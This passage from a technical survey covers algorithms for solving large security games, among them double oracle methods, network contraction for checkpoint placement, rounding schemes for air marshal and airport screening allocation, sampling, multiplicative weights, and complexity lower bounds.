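More recently, *CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to choose the starting strategies for inspection games whose payoffs change from day to day while the possible actions stay the same. The model ranks actions by how useful they were in earlier games, and the top-ranked ones form the first restricted game. In tests with up to 9,880 actions per player, this method needed fewer best-response searches than other starting methods. A poor prediction can slow the program down, but the program still accepts a strategy only if L and U are close enough.

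### Shrinking the map

Removing streets before solving the game can also speed up the computation. In *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games with Cut-Based Graph Contraction*, Iwashita, Ohori and colleagues (2016) first choose candidate streets for checkpoints. They then contract every other street, merging its two ends into a single node, because the attacker can always use that street safely.

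The researchers prove that, once the candidate streets are fixed, an optimal strategy on the contracted map gives the same payoff when carried back to the full map, and is the best possible strategy with checkpoints on those streets only. They also merge parallel streets into one wide street. If a wide street stands for w streets and has d checkpoints, an attacker who takes it is stopped with probability d/w.

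The RANGER example shows how much this can save. It has three parallel roads to target 1, worth 1, and one road onward to target 2, worth 2. With two checkpoints there are six allocations and six routes. Merging the parallel roads leaves two of each:

| | Both checkpoints on the wide road | One on each road |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker stops at target 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Attacker goes on to target 2 | 2/3 | 0 |

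The defender plays the first column with probability 2/3, and the attacker gets 4/9 from either target, which is the exact value of the original game.

The MiCANS algorithm loses exactness when it chooses candidate streets. It starts with a minimum cut around the most valuable targets and solves the reduced game. It then adds a minimum cut around the targets that the attacker strikes in that solution, and repeats this until it finds no new streets. These cuts may not include the streets an optimal strategy needs.

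Iwashita and colleagues compared MiCANS with SNARES on about 23,000 small random games. MiCANS found the optimum in 99.6 percent of them, and its worst result had expected damage 12.9 percent above the optimum. The comparison left out games that SNARES could not solve, so it does not show how good the strategies are on the hardest games. MiCANS always computes the correct damage for its own strategy, but it does not provide a lower limit to show how much better another strategy could be.

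MiCANS is much faster than SNARES, and its running time varies less. On a Mumbai map with 33,603 streets and the same numbers of targets and checkpoints as in the SNARES tests, every MiCANS run took 10 to 30 seconds. The researchers' own version of SNARES often failed to finish overnight with five checkpoints. An agency that needs an exact answer can still use MiCANS to generate starting strategies for SNARES, which made SNARES about five times faster in preliminary tests on small networks.

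### How many rounds it can take

The method is proven correct, but it may generate every pure strategy before it stops. For example, consider a game where each player picks a whole number from 1 to N, and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. If both start with 1 and the oracles always return the next number up, each round adds one number and the method goes through all N. If the numbers have 40 binary digits, that is about 10¹² rounds.

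Any higher number is an equally good response here, so the oracles could always return N, and the method would then stop after two rounds. But if winning by exactly one has a payoff of 2 instead of 1, the next number up is the only best response, and the method has to go through all N numbers. The optimal strategy is still just to pick N, so a small support does not guarantee few rounds.

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that the algorithm can take exponentially many rounds in two standard classes of game with several moves. In partially observable stochastic games, where players act repeatedly without seeing the full situation, the result holds however the algorithm breaks ties. In extensive-form games, which are represented as a tree of possible moves, it holds only if the algorithm breaks ties in the worst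 possible way. Neither result covers games in which each player makes a single choice, such as the Mumbai checkpoints.

Useful upper bounds are also scarce. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) describes a variant that explores more strategies in each round. For one constructed game, the average number of rounds it needs is at most about 2 + 2S, where S is the size of the equilibrium's support. Bounds for general games are hard to obtain, according to the paper.

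In practice the restricted games have usually stayed small. RUGGED took 310 rounds on the 50-node network, which has 749,700 possible allocations of two checkpoints and 2.8 × 10¹⁴ routes from its first node to its last. *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2024) also describes a low number of rounds as typical. The computation needed in each round is often the larger problem. *Modelling Network Resilience* (2026), for instance, proves that computing a best response is NP-hard for both players in another network attack and defense game.

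A police force might also want to stop early so that it has only a few allocations to learn. Afiouni and colleagues show that this can work badly, because the best strategy with three allocations may share none of them with the best strategy with four. A method that only adds allocations therefore cannot be relied on to find either. The researchers instead use an integer program to find the best strategy with a fixed number of allocations, and in their tests, strategies with few allocations often achieved more than 90 percent of the value of the game.

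### The hardest number of guards

SNARES took far longer to place five checkpoints in Mumbai than to place one or fifteen. Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe (2012), in *The Deployment-to-Saturation Ratio in Security Games*, had already found this pattern in several other kinds of security game. The ratio is the number of resources the defender has divided by the number at which adding more stops helping her. In a game where each guard protects one target, 8 guards and 15 targets give a ratio of 8/15, or 0.53.

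They tested eight algorithms, including DOBSS, ERASER and ASPEN, on random games, 100 for each setting. Running times rose and then fell as the ratio went from 0 to 1, and the hardest games had ratios between 0.48 and 0.54. With 75 targets, ERASER was slowest with 37 guards. With 100 flights and 500 tours of two flights, ASPEN was slowest with 20 marshals, at 6.4 seconds.

The reported saturation point in the ASPEN test is 40 marshals, which puts the peak at a ratio of 0.5. But 40 marshals on two-flight tours can protect at most 80 of the 100 flights, so that number doesn't fit the description of saturation as full coverage. Full coverage needs at least 50 marshals, which would put the peak at 0.4 or lower. The choice of saturation point affects the exact location of the peak but not the easy-hard-easy pattern.

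The researchers link the peak to a phase transition, a sudden change in whether a typical game has a solution of a given quality. They took the median payoff that defenders achieved at a ratio of 0.5 and measured how often a defender could reach it at other ratios. About half of the games reach it at 0.5 by definition. The more informative result is that the shift from almost no games reaching it to almost all of them became sharper as the number of targets rose from 50 to 150, as happens in other hard problems as they grow.

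Optimizing the strategy also helps most in games near the peak. The researchers compared ERASER's optimal strategy with a simple lottery that spread k guards evenly over the 2k most attractive targets. With 50 targets and payoffs between −10 and 10, ERASER's strategy was better by 5.07 at a ratio of 0.5 and by only 0.21 at a ratio of 1.

Many published speed tests used easier games. Jain and colleagues calculated that the scaling tests of RUGGED mostly used a ratio of 0.20, and otherwise 0.10. Those running times are therefore of little use for predicting how long RUGGED would take for a city with enough checkpoints to block about half of what it needs to.

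## Rounding and approximate best responses

Column generation and the double oracle method end with an exact search for a best response. That search is often NP-hard, so in a large enough game it may take too long to finish. The defender can instead use a faster search that finds good strategies but not always the best ones, or compute coverage probabilities and round them into real allocations.

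### Errors of a fixed size

Suppose each oracle in the double oracle method always finds a response within e of the best one. The method stops when neither oracle can improve on the restricted game's value, r. At that point the attacker's true best response earns him at most r + e against the defender's mix, and her true best response holds his mix to no less than r − e. With L and U as the exact limits from the previous section and v as the value of the full game,

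```
r − e  ≤  L  ≤  v  ≤  U  ≤  r + e
```

The defender's mix therefore has an exploitability of at most 2e. As with the heuristics in SNARES, only the errors in the last round matter.

The following game reaches the limit of 2e. The entries are the attacker's payoffs, and each oracle can miss by 1:

| | Defender plays a | Defender plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker plays c | 10 | 9 |
| Attacker plays d | 11 | 9 |

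If the method starts with a and c, the restricted value is 10. The attacker would gain only 1 by switching to d, and the defender would lose only 1 less by switching to b, so both oracles may return the strategies they already have. The defender then plays a and can lose 11, although she would never lose more than 9 by playing b.

Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Online Double Oracle*, prove that a method with approximate best-response oracles ends in an e-Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than e by changing strategy alone. This bounds each player's gain only against the opponent's current mix, so the defender's exploitability can be as high as 2e. In column generation, only the defender's oracle can be inexact, and the exploitability is at most e.

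Some programs stop early, as *Layered Graph Security Games* does when it ends the double oracle method once U − L falls below a chosen threshold. If the oracles are approximate, the measured gap can be too small by the sum of their errors, so the program has to add those errors to the gap. An integer-programming solver that runs out of time usually provides a bound on the best answer it might have missed, which gives the value of the error e.

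These bounds do not hold in general-sum games, where a small error can make the attacker switch targets. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* therefore proves its error bound for a weaker equilibrium, in which the attacker's response only has to be nearly optimal.

### Errors of a fixed proportion

Fast algorithms for NP-hard problems more often guarantee a result within some factor of the best, such as a cost of at most twice the minimum. The same argument works for such guarantees if all payoffs are positive. Suppose the defender's oracle finds a response that costs her at most β times the minimum, and the attacker's finds one that earns him at least 1/α of the maximum. When the method stops, U is at most αr and L is at least r/β, so the defender's mix costs her at most αβ times the value of the game.

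*Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, 2017) proves a guarantee of this kind, with polynomial-time algorithms, for games in which only one player has too many strategies to list. In one of these games, an opponent hides an explosive device in one of n boxes. Each box has a search cost, and the searcher must open some boxes before others. Her pure strategies are the up to n! permitted search orders. Finding the order with the lowest expected cost against known hiding probabilities is an NP-hard scheduling problem, but fast algorithms can find an order with at most twice that cost. These algorithms can be used to compute a search strategy whose expected cost is at most twice the value of the game.

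Adding 100 to every payoff leaves the optimal strategies unchanged and doesn't affect a guarantee of being within a fixed error e of optimal, but it makes a guarantee of being within a factor of 2 much weaker. The strength of a proportional guarantee also depends on whether the factor applies to the defender's losses or, as in the SNARES guarantee, to her savings. Suppose she loses 100 in a successful attack and the best strategy reduces her expected loss to 10. A strategy with at most twice the optimal loss loses at most 20, while one with at least half the optimal savings may lose 55.

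A proportional guarantee can also require many more pure strategies. Suppose a convoy takes one of 100 roads and an attacker ambushes one, with a loss of 1 if they meet. If the convoy chooses uniformly among all 100 roads, its expected loss is 0.01. If it chooses uniformly among ten, an attacker who ambushes one of those ten raises the expected loss to 0.1, which is only 0.09 higher but ten times as large. Hellerstein and colleagues prove that in some games any strategy within a fixed factor of the optimum needs a support that grows in proportion to n.

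### Rounding with a fixed number of guards

Coverage probabilities avoid the search for a best response, but the defender still has to turn them into an allocation each day. In the four-target game with one strike and two guards, the optimal coverage of A, B, C and D is 0.2, 0.467, 0.6 and 0.733. Independent rounding decides about each target separately, like tossing four weighted coins. It needs two guards on average, but the number varies from day to day:

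| Guards needed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rounding | 4.6% | 24.5% | 41.5% | 25.4% | 4.1% |
| Dependent rounding | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

On about 29 percent of days, the coin tosses require more guards than the defender has. On another 29 percent, at least one guard is idle.

Dependent rounding links the decisions so that the total never changes. Comb sampling is one such method. Another moves probability between two targets at a time until one of them reaches 0 or 1:

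1. A and B have 0.667 between them. All of it goes to A with probability 0.3 and to B with probability 0.7.
2. The winner's 0.667 and C's 0.6 add up to 1.267, so one of these two targets gets 1 and the other 0.267. The winner of the first step gets the 1 with probability 6/11.
3. The target with 0.267 and D have exactly 1 between them. The second guard goes to D with probability 0.733 and otherwise to the other target.

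Every run uses exactly two guards, and each step keeps every target's average coverage unchanged. For example, A's average coverage is 0.3 × (6/11 + 5/11 × 0.267) = 0.2.

### Checkpoints without an exact search

Rounding can also come with a guarantee when payoffs are not additive. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (Wilder, 2017) applies rounding to games of the Mumbai type, where the defender earns the target's value if a checkpoint stops the attacker and nothing otherwise. Its algorithm, EQUATOR, first assumes that the police decide independently whether to put a checkpoint on each street. The attacker's chance of getting through is then a product of one factor per street. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the attacker's best route is an ordinary shortest path, whereas finding the best route against coordinated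 checkpoints is NP-hard.

Independent checkpoints can catch fewer attackers than coordinated ones. If a route has n streets and the police cover each one on 1/n of days, coordinated checkpoints can catch every attacker, while independent ones catch 75 percent with two streets and 65 percent with ten. The share never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Optimizing the independent probabilities may reduce the result by another factor of 1 − 1/e.

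Swap rounding, a form of dependent rounding, then merges whole allocations at random until one is left, which gives a set of checkpoints within the limit. On average, this set is at least as good as one chosen by independent placement. The defender therefore gets at least 0.63², or about 40 percent, of the best possible payoff, minus a small error that more computing time can reduce. If there is one target and the best strategy stops 90 percent of attacks, this guarantees stopping only about 36 percent. In Wilder's experiments, however, the strategies were close to optimal.

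### One model for marshals and airport screening

Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling-up Stackelberg Security Games Applications using Approximations*, developed a rounding method for air marshals and airport security checks. They describe both as adversarial randomized allocation games, in which the defender fills in a table with whole numbers. Each constraint applies to the sum of a group of cells, and a target's coverage is a weighted sum of cells.

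For air marshals, the rows are marshals, the columns are tours, and a 1 means the marshal flies the tour. Each row adds up to at most 1, and the cells for all tours that include a given flight also add up to at most 1. For airport screening, the rows are teams of machines, such as an X-ray machine with a metal detector. Each column is a group of passengers with the same flight and risk level, and each entry is the number of passengers in the group that the team screens. Each column adds up to the size of its group, and each machine type has a limited capacity across all the teams that use it.

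Allowing fractions in the table gives a linear program that has about one unknown per cell and is quick to solve. As with ERASER-C, its answer is an upper limit on the defender's payoff, but the defender may not be able to implement the fractional table.

### How hard it is to get close

Xu proved that solving a security game exactly is as hard as finding the defender's exact best response. Sinha and colleagues extend this result to approximate solutions. They turn a best-response problem into a game with a single target, where the defender's payoff is the quantity to maximize. An algorithm that solves this game to within a factor r of the optimum returns a mixture of a manageable number of allocations. The mixture's average payoff is at least 1/r of the maximum, so at least one of its allocations also reaches that payoff and is an approximate best response with the same factor r.

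Their proof covers only this direction. For games with positive payoffs, the argument of Hellerstein and colleagues proves the other direction if the two players' roles are exchanged. Xu also mentions a counterpart by Immorlica and colleagues, in which a polynomial-time algorithm that can make the additive error of the best response as small as desired implies another that can do the same for the equilibrium.

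In the worst case, any approximation is NP-hard, because finding even one legal allocation is NP-hard. This can happen when the rules require exactly k marshals' tours with no shared flights. Ordinary marshal and screening games always have legal allocations, but Sinha and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of n^(1−ε) for any ε above zero, where n measures the size of the table. For large n, this rules out any useful guarantee.

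The proof uses the independent set problem, the problem of finding the largest set of nodes in a network with no two directly linked. Each node becomes a tour, and each link becomes a flight that two tours share, so the tours in use at one time always form an independent set. But the result depends on which outcome has a payoff of zero. In the game built for the proof, a simple strategy protects every valuable flight at least half the time, and its payoff is zero. If a constant is added to all payoffs so that an unprotected valuable flight counts as zero, the same strategy is within a factor of 2 of the optimum.

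### Rounding and then repairing

The method of Sinha and colleagues solves the linear program, applies comb sampling to one set of limits, and then repairs any others that the result breaks. Their example has three groups of passengers. X-ray machines can handle 7 people and metal detectors 15. The arrows show how each entry changes:

| Screening team | Group of 2 | Group of 5 | Group of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
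| X-ray only | 0.5 → 0 | 1.5 → 2 | 0.5 → 1 → 0 |
| X-ray and metal detector | 1.5 → 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Metal detector only | 0 | 0.5 → 0 | 9.5 → 9 → 10 |

Comb sampling within each column keeps the group sizes correct, but it assigns 8 people to the X-ray machines. The repair step moves one person in the largest group from the X-ray machines to a metal detector. It chooses the largest group because moving one person changes that group's detection probability the least.

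For air marshals, comb sampling gives each marshal at most one tour, but two marshals may be assigned to the same flight. A repair step then cancels tours, starting with those that include the most double-booked flights and no correctly covered ones. If there are no such tours, it cancels a random one of the tours that cover the double-booked flight.

Sinha and colleagues prove that each flight keeps at least 1/(2^C · k) of its coverage in the linear program, where k is the number of marshals and C is the largest number of flights that share tours with any one flight. The proof assumes that a double-booked flight always ends up with no marshal, and that any flight sharing tours with a correctly covered flight has an even chance of taking away its marshal. In their largest comparison, with ten marshals, 900 flights and 1,000 tours of five flights, a typical flight shares tours with about 22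 others, so the guarantee is less than one forty-millionth of the coverage.

Measured losses were far smaller. Averaged over 30 random games, the method's payoff was 19 percent worse than column generation's with 300 flights and 5 percent worse with 900. Column generation reached its one-hour limit at 700 flights, so the 5 percent gap may come from a comparison with unfinished runs. The method handled 3,500 flights, about the number of international flights that leave the United States each day, in under five seconds. ASPEN's published tests stopped at 200 flights. The company that manages the marshals' software told the researchers that its column generation runs for hours and stops before finishing.

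The 5 percent is a share of the total payoff, most of which the marshals cannot influence. The defender got −1 for an attack on a protected flight and between −2 and −10 for an unprotected one. Without marshals, she would get −10. Ten marshals can cover at most 50 of the 900 flights. Even if they could spread this coverage freely, her best payoff would be about −7.6. A loss of 5 percent is about 0.38, or roughly a sixth of the 2.4 gained by using marshals. By the same calculation, the loss for 300 flights is about a quarter of the gain.

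### Screening airport passengers

Screening games already had a slower but more careful method. Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016) introduced these games in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, joint work with the US Transportation Security Administration, which was planning to match each passenger's screening to their risk level and flight. The attacker chooses a flight and a method of attack, but not his risk level, which the agency assigns. The researchers proved that finding the best screening strategy is NP-hard.

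The Marginal Guided Algorithm starts from the same kind of linear program and tightens its constraints until the solution is implementable. It relies on Budish and colleagues' extension of the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, which guarantees that every solution is implementable if the constraints split into two families, and any two groups of cells within a family are either disjoint or nested. The passenger groups form one such family, but the machine limits usually don't form the other, because some teams use two machine types.

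The algorithm removes each overlap by splitting a machine's capacity into two whole-number parts, one for the shared teams and one for the rest. In the paper's example, nine passengers go through two machine types, each with a capacity of 6. The linear program sends 3 to the first machine only, 3.2 to the second only, and 2.8 to both. No whole-number split of the second machine's capacity has room for both 2.8 and 3.2. Splitting the first machine's capacity into 3 and 3 leaves room for both 3 and 2.8, so the original solution remains feasible.

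A split is harmless if the shared total is a whole number or if the machine has at least one place to spare. Otherwise the algorithm creates two versions of the problem, one with the shared total rounded down and one with it rounded up, and then optimizes over mixtures of all the versions. The result is guaranteed to be optimal if the algorithm never needs a second version, but it matched the linear program's upper limit in all the random games that Brown and colleagues tested. Column generation did worse because it usually hit its limit of 1,000 rounds first.

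The number of versions grows with the number of flights. In later tests by Sinha and colleagues, the algorithm reached the one-hour limit beyond 110 flights, but up to 220 flights an hour can leave Atlanta's airport. Their rounding method took 10 seconds for 110 flights and under 25 seconds for 280. Its average loss was at most 1.49 percent where they could compare the two methods.

The proof for screening limits the loss to a factor c, but it assumes that the repairs never reduce any group's detection probability by more than that factor. The good results come from choosing the repairs well. When the repair step started with the smallest passenger groups instead of the largest, the loss rose by almost 35 percent at 110 flights.

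## Sampling the matrix and learning by repeated play

The methods so far all exploit some structure in the defender's problem, such as payoffs that add up or a best-response search that a fast algorithm can approximate. Two other approaches can start without such structure. One solves a random sample of the matrix, and the other has two simulated players learn by playing the game many times. Both rely on the fact that there is always a near-optimal strategy that mixes relatively few pure strategies.

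### Short lists of allocations

Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved in 1994 that each player in a zero-sum game has a near-optimal strategy that draws uniformly from a short list, with repeats allowed. If the opponent has N pure strategies, a list of this length comes within e of the value:

```
k  =  ln(N) / (2e²)
```

Here e is measured as a fraction of the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs in the matrix. Althöfer found the same result independently. According to *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996), his version replaces any mixed strategy with one that uses few pure strategies and changes each payoff by at most e.

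With 100 targets and ten strikes, the attacker has 1.7 × 10¹³ pure strategies, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 30. For e = 0.1, a list of about 1,500 allocations is therefore enough, even if payoffs are not additive. The linear program's own bound on the support is the number of rows in the matrix, which is too large to be useful here at 17 trillion. That bound is better when the attacker has only one strike, because it gives an exact solution with 100 allocations, while the formula gives 231 and leaves an error.

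Random sampling shows that a short list exists. Suppose k allocations are drawn independently from the defender's optimal strategy. Against any one attack, the average payoff over the list has expected value at most v, the value of the game, and the probability that it exceeds v by more than e is at most exp(−2ke²). When k is above ln(N)/(2e²), this probability is less than 1/N, so the expected number of the N attacks whose average payoff exceeds v + e is less than one. At least one list must therefore have no such attacks.

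The proof uses draws from the optimal strategy, which the defender does not have. It is still useful to a defender who can sample her optimal strategy but cannot list it, as with the maximum-entropy strategy. In the one-strike game with 100 targets, a fixed list of 461 draws from that strategy is within 0.1 of optimal with probability 99 percent.

### Keeping the list very short

The theorem is too weak to help a police force that wants only five allocations. The table gives the lowest payoff the defender can hold the attacker to in the four-target game with two guards and one strike. In one column she chooses the probabilities freely, and in the other she draws uniformly from a list that may contain repeats.

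| Allocations on the list | Free probabilities | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 15 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Equal probabilities are simpler to carry out, but they can work poorly on short lists, where six allocations do worse than five. Afiouni and colleagues prove that adding an allocation can hurt in general when the probabilities are equal, so they let the probabilities vary. They also prove that an extra allocation sometimes helps more than the one before it, so a defender who lengthens her list until the gains seem to stop may stop too early.

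Finding the best short list is NP-hard. When the defender has few pure strategies, their integer program uses one yes-or-no variable for each. When she has trillions, it describes each allocation on the list separately. Let q(i) be the probability of the i-th allocation on the list, and let g(i, t) be 1 if that allocation guards target t and 0 if not. The program needs their product, which it gets from three linear constraints:

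```
x(i, t)  ≤  q(i),     x(i, t)  ≤  g(i, t),     x(i, t)  ≥  q(i) − (1 − g(i, t))
```

The constraints force x(i, t) to equal q(i) if g(i, t) is 1, and zero otherwise. A list of five allocations over 100 targets takes 500 yes-or-no variables. If the attacker also has too many strategies to list, the program adds his best responses one at a time, as in the double oracle method.

### Solving a random sample of the matrix

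When the payoff matrix has no structure to exploit, the defender can pick some allocations and some attacks at random, solve the small game they form, and use the resulting strategy in the full game. *Hide-and-Seek with Directional Sensing* (Borri, Bopardikar and colleagues, 2011) describes a version in which both players do this separately and then play their strategies against each other. *Randomized Sampling for Large Zero-Sum Games* (Bopardikar, Borri and colleagues) gives a fuller treatment, in which only the defender has to use this method. The attacker can use any method to choose a strategy from his own random sample.

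Suppose the defender samples r of her allocations, the attacker considers at most s attacks, and both draw attacks from the same distribution. If she samples at least

```
( (r + 1)/δ − 1 ) · s
```

attacks, then with probability at least 1 − δ the attacker gets no more than the value she computed for her small game. With r = 10, s = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, she needs 1,099,000 attacks. The size of the full matrix does not appear in the formula.

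The defender's sample consists of 1,099 batches of 1,000 attacks, and the attacker's sample is one more batch from the same source. Her small linear program has so few unknowns that at most 11 of the 1,100 batches determine its solution. The attacker's batch is equally likely to be any of the 1,100, so the chance that it is one of those 11 and would have changed her answer is at most 11/1,100, or 1 percent.

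This guarantee does not limit how much an attacker could gain by best-responding over the whole matrix. Suppose the attacker strikes 10 of 100 targets and earns 1 for each one that is open, but one set of ten brings down a whole network and earns 1,000 if all ten are open. The chance that 1,099,000 random attacks include that set is about 1 in 16 million.

Without the special set, the defender's best strategy is to spread her ten guards evenly, which limits the attacker to 9. Under that strategy, all ten targets in the special set are open at once 33 percent of the time, so an attacker who knows about the set gets about 336. If the defender had known about it, she could have kept one guard permanently at one of those ten targets and spread the other nine evenly over the remaining 99, limiting the attacker to at most 9.09. The guarantee still holds because an attacker who samples will almost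 certainly miss the special set too.

The guarantee also does not imply that the defender's computed value is close to the value of the game, because she considered only ten of her own allocations and better ones may exist.

Bopardikar and colleagues extend the result to attackers who sample from a different distribution than the defender. If a bad event is at most µ times as likely under the attacker's distribution as under the defender's, she needs about µ times as many samples. If she keeps the same number, the chance of failure can rise from δ to µδ. (The paper prints δ/µ, which is inconsistent with its formula.) An attacker who always picks the special set makes µ very large. The defender can safely leave out of her sample any attack that does worse than another against every allocation, so knowing which attacks are strong reduces the problem.

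They also give a way for the defender to check a strategy she already has with less computation, by sampling attacks and recording the worst result. For 99 percent confidence against an attacker who considers 1,000 attacks, she needs to sample 99,000. This check has the same limitation.

One test of sampling used a game in which one player hides an object at one of ten points and the other visits the points in some order. There are 10!, or 3,628,800, possible routes. The hider wanted 99 percent confidence, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that an unlucky sample would void this guarantee. Against a searcher who considers ten routes, the hider must sample 36,690 routes. Against one who considers 1,000, the formula gives 3,669,000, which is more than the number of possible routes. Solving a much smaller sample and then checking the result gave nearly as good a value.

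### Learning by repeated play

The multiplicative weights method, also known as Hedge, needs no random sample. It has the attacker keep a weight for each of his pure strategies, all equal at first, and repeats three steps:

1. The attacker plays each pure strategy with probability proportional to its weight.
2. The defender plays her best response.
3. The weight of each attack is multiplied by exp(η × its payoff), where η is a small constant.

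After T rounds, the defender's strategy is to draw uniformly from her T responses.

In the one-strike game with four targets, the defender's best response is to guard the two targets with the largest product of worth and weight. Let η be 0.1. In the first round these are C and D, so A and B gain weight. B's product is then 3 × exp(0.3) = 4.05, just above C's 4, and in the second round she guards B and D. The table shows how often she has guarded each target after a number of rounds:

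| Rounds | A | B | C | D | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Optimum | 0.2 | 0.467 | 0.6 | 0.733 | 1.6 |

The proof that this works uses the attacker's regret, meaning how much more he would have earned by always playing his best single attack. The defender's best responses hold him to an average of at most v. His best single attack can therefore average at most v plus his regret per round, and this average is exactly what he gets from that attack against her final strategy. With a well-chosen η, regret per round is at most √(ln N / 2T) times the payoff range, so the exploitability is at most e after

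```
T  =  ln(N) / (2e²)
```

rounds. This is Lipton and Young's number again. The method is in effect their proof turned into an algorithm. In algnotes' *Sparse strategies for zero-sum matrix games*, the derivation replaces each random draw from the unknown optimal strategy with the choice that keeps the expected damage lowest, and that choice is a best response to exponential weights.

For 1.7 × 10¹³ attacks, T is about 1,500 for an error of 0.1, 152,000 for 0.01 and 15 million for 0.001. These are worst-case figures. For an error of 0.2 in the four-target game, the formula gives 624 rounds, but the run above took 17. The version in algnotes guarantees a payoff within a percentage of the value, which takes fewer rounds if the value is small. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the value is 0.01, coming within 10 percent of it, an error of 0.001, takes about 610,000 rounds instead of 15 million.

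### Weights for trillions of strategies

The number of rounds depends only on the logarithm of N, but the method as described updates N weights in every round. When payoffs are additive, the weight of an attack is the product of one weight for each target it strikes. The program then only has to store and update the target weights, provided it can sum those products over all attacks.

It can do so without listing them. Let E(j, t) be the total weight of all sets of j targets among the first t. Each such set either leaves out target t or includes it, so

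```
E(j, t)  =  E(j, t − 1)  +  weight(t) · E(j − 1, t − 1)
```

If A, B, C and D have weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, the products of the weights in each pair sum to 2 for A and B alone, 11 once C is added and 35 once D is added. Pairs that include D contribute 4 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 24 of the 35, so the attacker strikes D with probability 24/35.

A kernelized version of the method computes these probabilities exactly for every target in each round. A sampling-based version draws one attack instead. In the example, it includes D with probability 24/35, and if D is included, it picks A, B or C as the second target with odds of 1 to 2 to 3. For ten strikes on 100 targets, the table of totals has 1,000 cells and replaces 17 trillion weights. The same idea works for routes on a road network without loops if the payoffs add up street by street. The idea fails for the Mumbai checkpoints, where one interception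 ends the attack, because the weight of a route is no longer a product over its streets.

The defender can also be the player who keeps weights, but the weights on her allocations may be hard to sum. For patrols that move through space and time, this sum is #P-hard to compute, although a best response is easy to find. For such cases, Kalai and Vempala (2005) give a method that adds random noise to each target's running total and then plays the best response to the result. It needs no weights, but it requires linear payoffs. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, observe that structure of this kind often reduces the running time to a power of log N.

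Sampling helps less when the matrix has no structure to exploit. Grigoriadis and Khachiyan's 1995 method draws one pure strategy for each player in each round and reads only the matching row and column. For a matrix with M rows and N columns, it takes time proportional to (M + N)/e², ignoring logarithms. That is far less than reading the whole matrix, but it still grows in proportion to the 17 trillion strategies. *Quantum Speedups for Zero-Sum Games via Improved Dynamic Gibbs Sampling* (Bouland, Getachew and colleagues, 2023) gives a quantum algorithm that replaces M + N with its square root but has a worse dependence on e.

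### The limits of best responses

Column generation and the double oracle method handle a huge matrix by computing best responses. Hazan and Koren asked how quickly an algorithm can approximate an equilibrium of an N by N matrix with no structure if it can look up any entry and get a best response to any mixed strategy instantly. They found an algorithm that comes within e of equilibrium in time proportional to √N/e², up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that no such algorithm can take less than about √N time, even if it only has to come within a quarter of the payoff range. For N = 1.7 × 10¹³, √N is about 4 million.

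In their proof, Hazan and Koren build games in which asking for a best response amounts to one step of a local search, where the searcher can only move from a point to a better neighbor. Aldous showed in 1983 that some search landscapes force any method to take a very large number of steps, and this construction extends his result to games.

Their result covers games in which each player makes a single choice, unlike Zhang and Sandholm's bounds on the double oracle method. Each round of that method takes time polynomial in the number of strategies found so far. If the method always finished within a number of rounds polynomial in log N, it would beat the √N limit, so in the worst case it must take far more rounds.

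Security games escape the limit when their payoffs have the right structure, as in the single-attack games that Xu's theorem covers.

If a short program computes the matrix entries and the solver can inspect that program, a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can construct near-optimal strategies, provided it gets instant answers to NP problems. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues show this in *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games*. Computing the exact value of such a game is EXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for all of them. Lipton and Young's short lists help explain the difference, because a near-optimal strategy is small enough to write down and check, while an exactly optimal one may not be.

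### Counting queries

A more powerful kind of question is a matrix-vector query. The algorithm names a mixed strategy for each player and learns the expected payoff of every pure strategy against it. Multiplicative weights uses such queries, and its number of rounds grows with 1/e². Since the early 2000s, better methods had needed about 1/e queries, and nobody improved on this until *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (2025). Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2026), in *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity*, then reduced the number further. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large:

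| Method | Growth in queries | For e = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 1/e² | 1,000,000 |
| Best methods before 2025 | 1/e | 1,000 |
| 2025 method | 1/e^(8/9) | 464 |
| Karmarkar and colleagues | 1/e^(2/3) | 100 |

The bound in the last line cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors in large enough games. Kornowski and Shamir proved this for deterministic algorithms. Wu and Fang (2026), in *Randomized Matvec Lower Bounds for Simplex-Based Matrix Games*, proved it for algorithms that use random choices. An AI system carried out almost all of the work for the second paper.

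The number of strategies matters too. Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, considers two players who learn by repeated play without random choices, and builds a matrix that is bad for their particular method. Each round, the construction adds entries that are consistent with everything the players have seen and that keep about half of the remaining strategies looking equally good, so it can continue for roughly log₂ N rounds, where N is the number of strategies.

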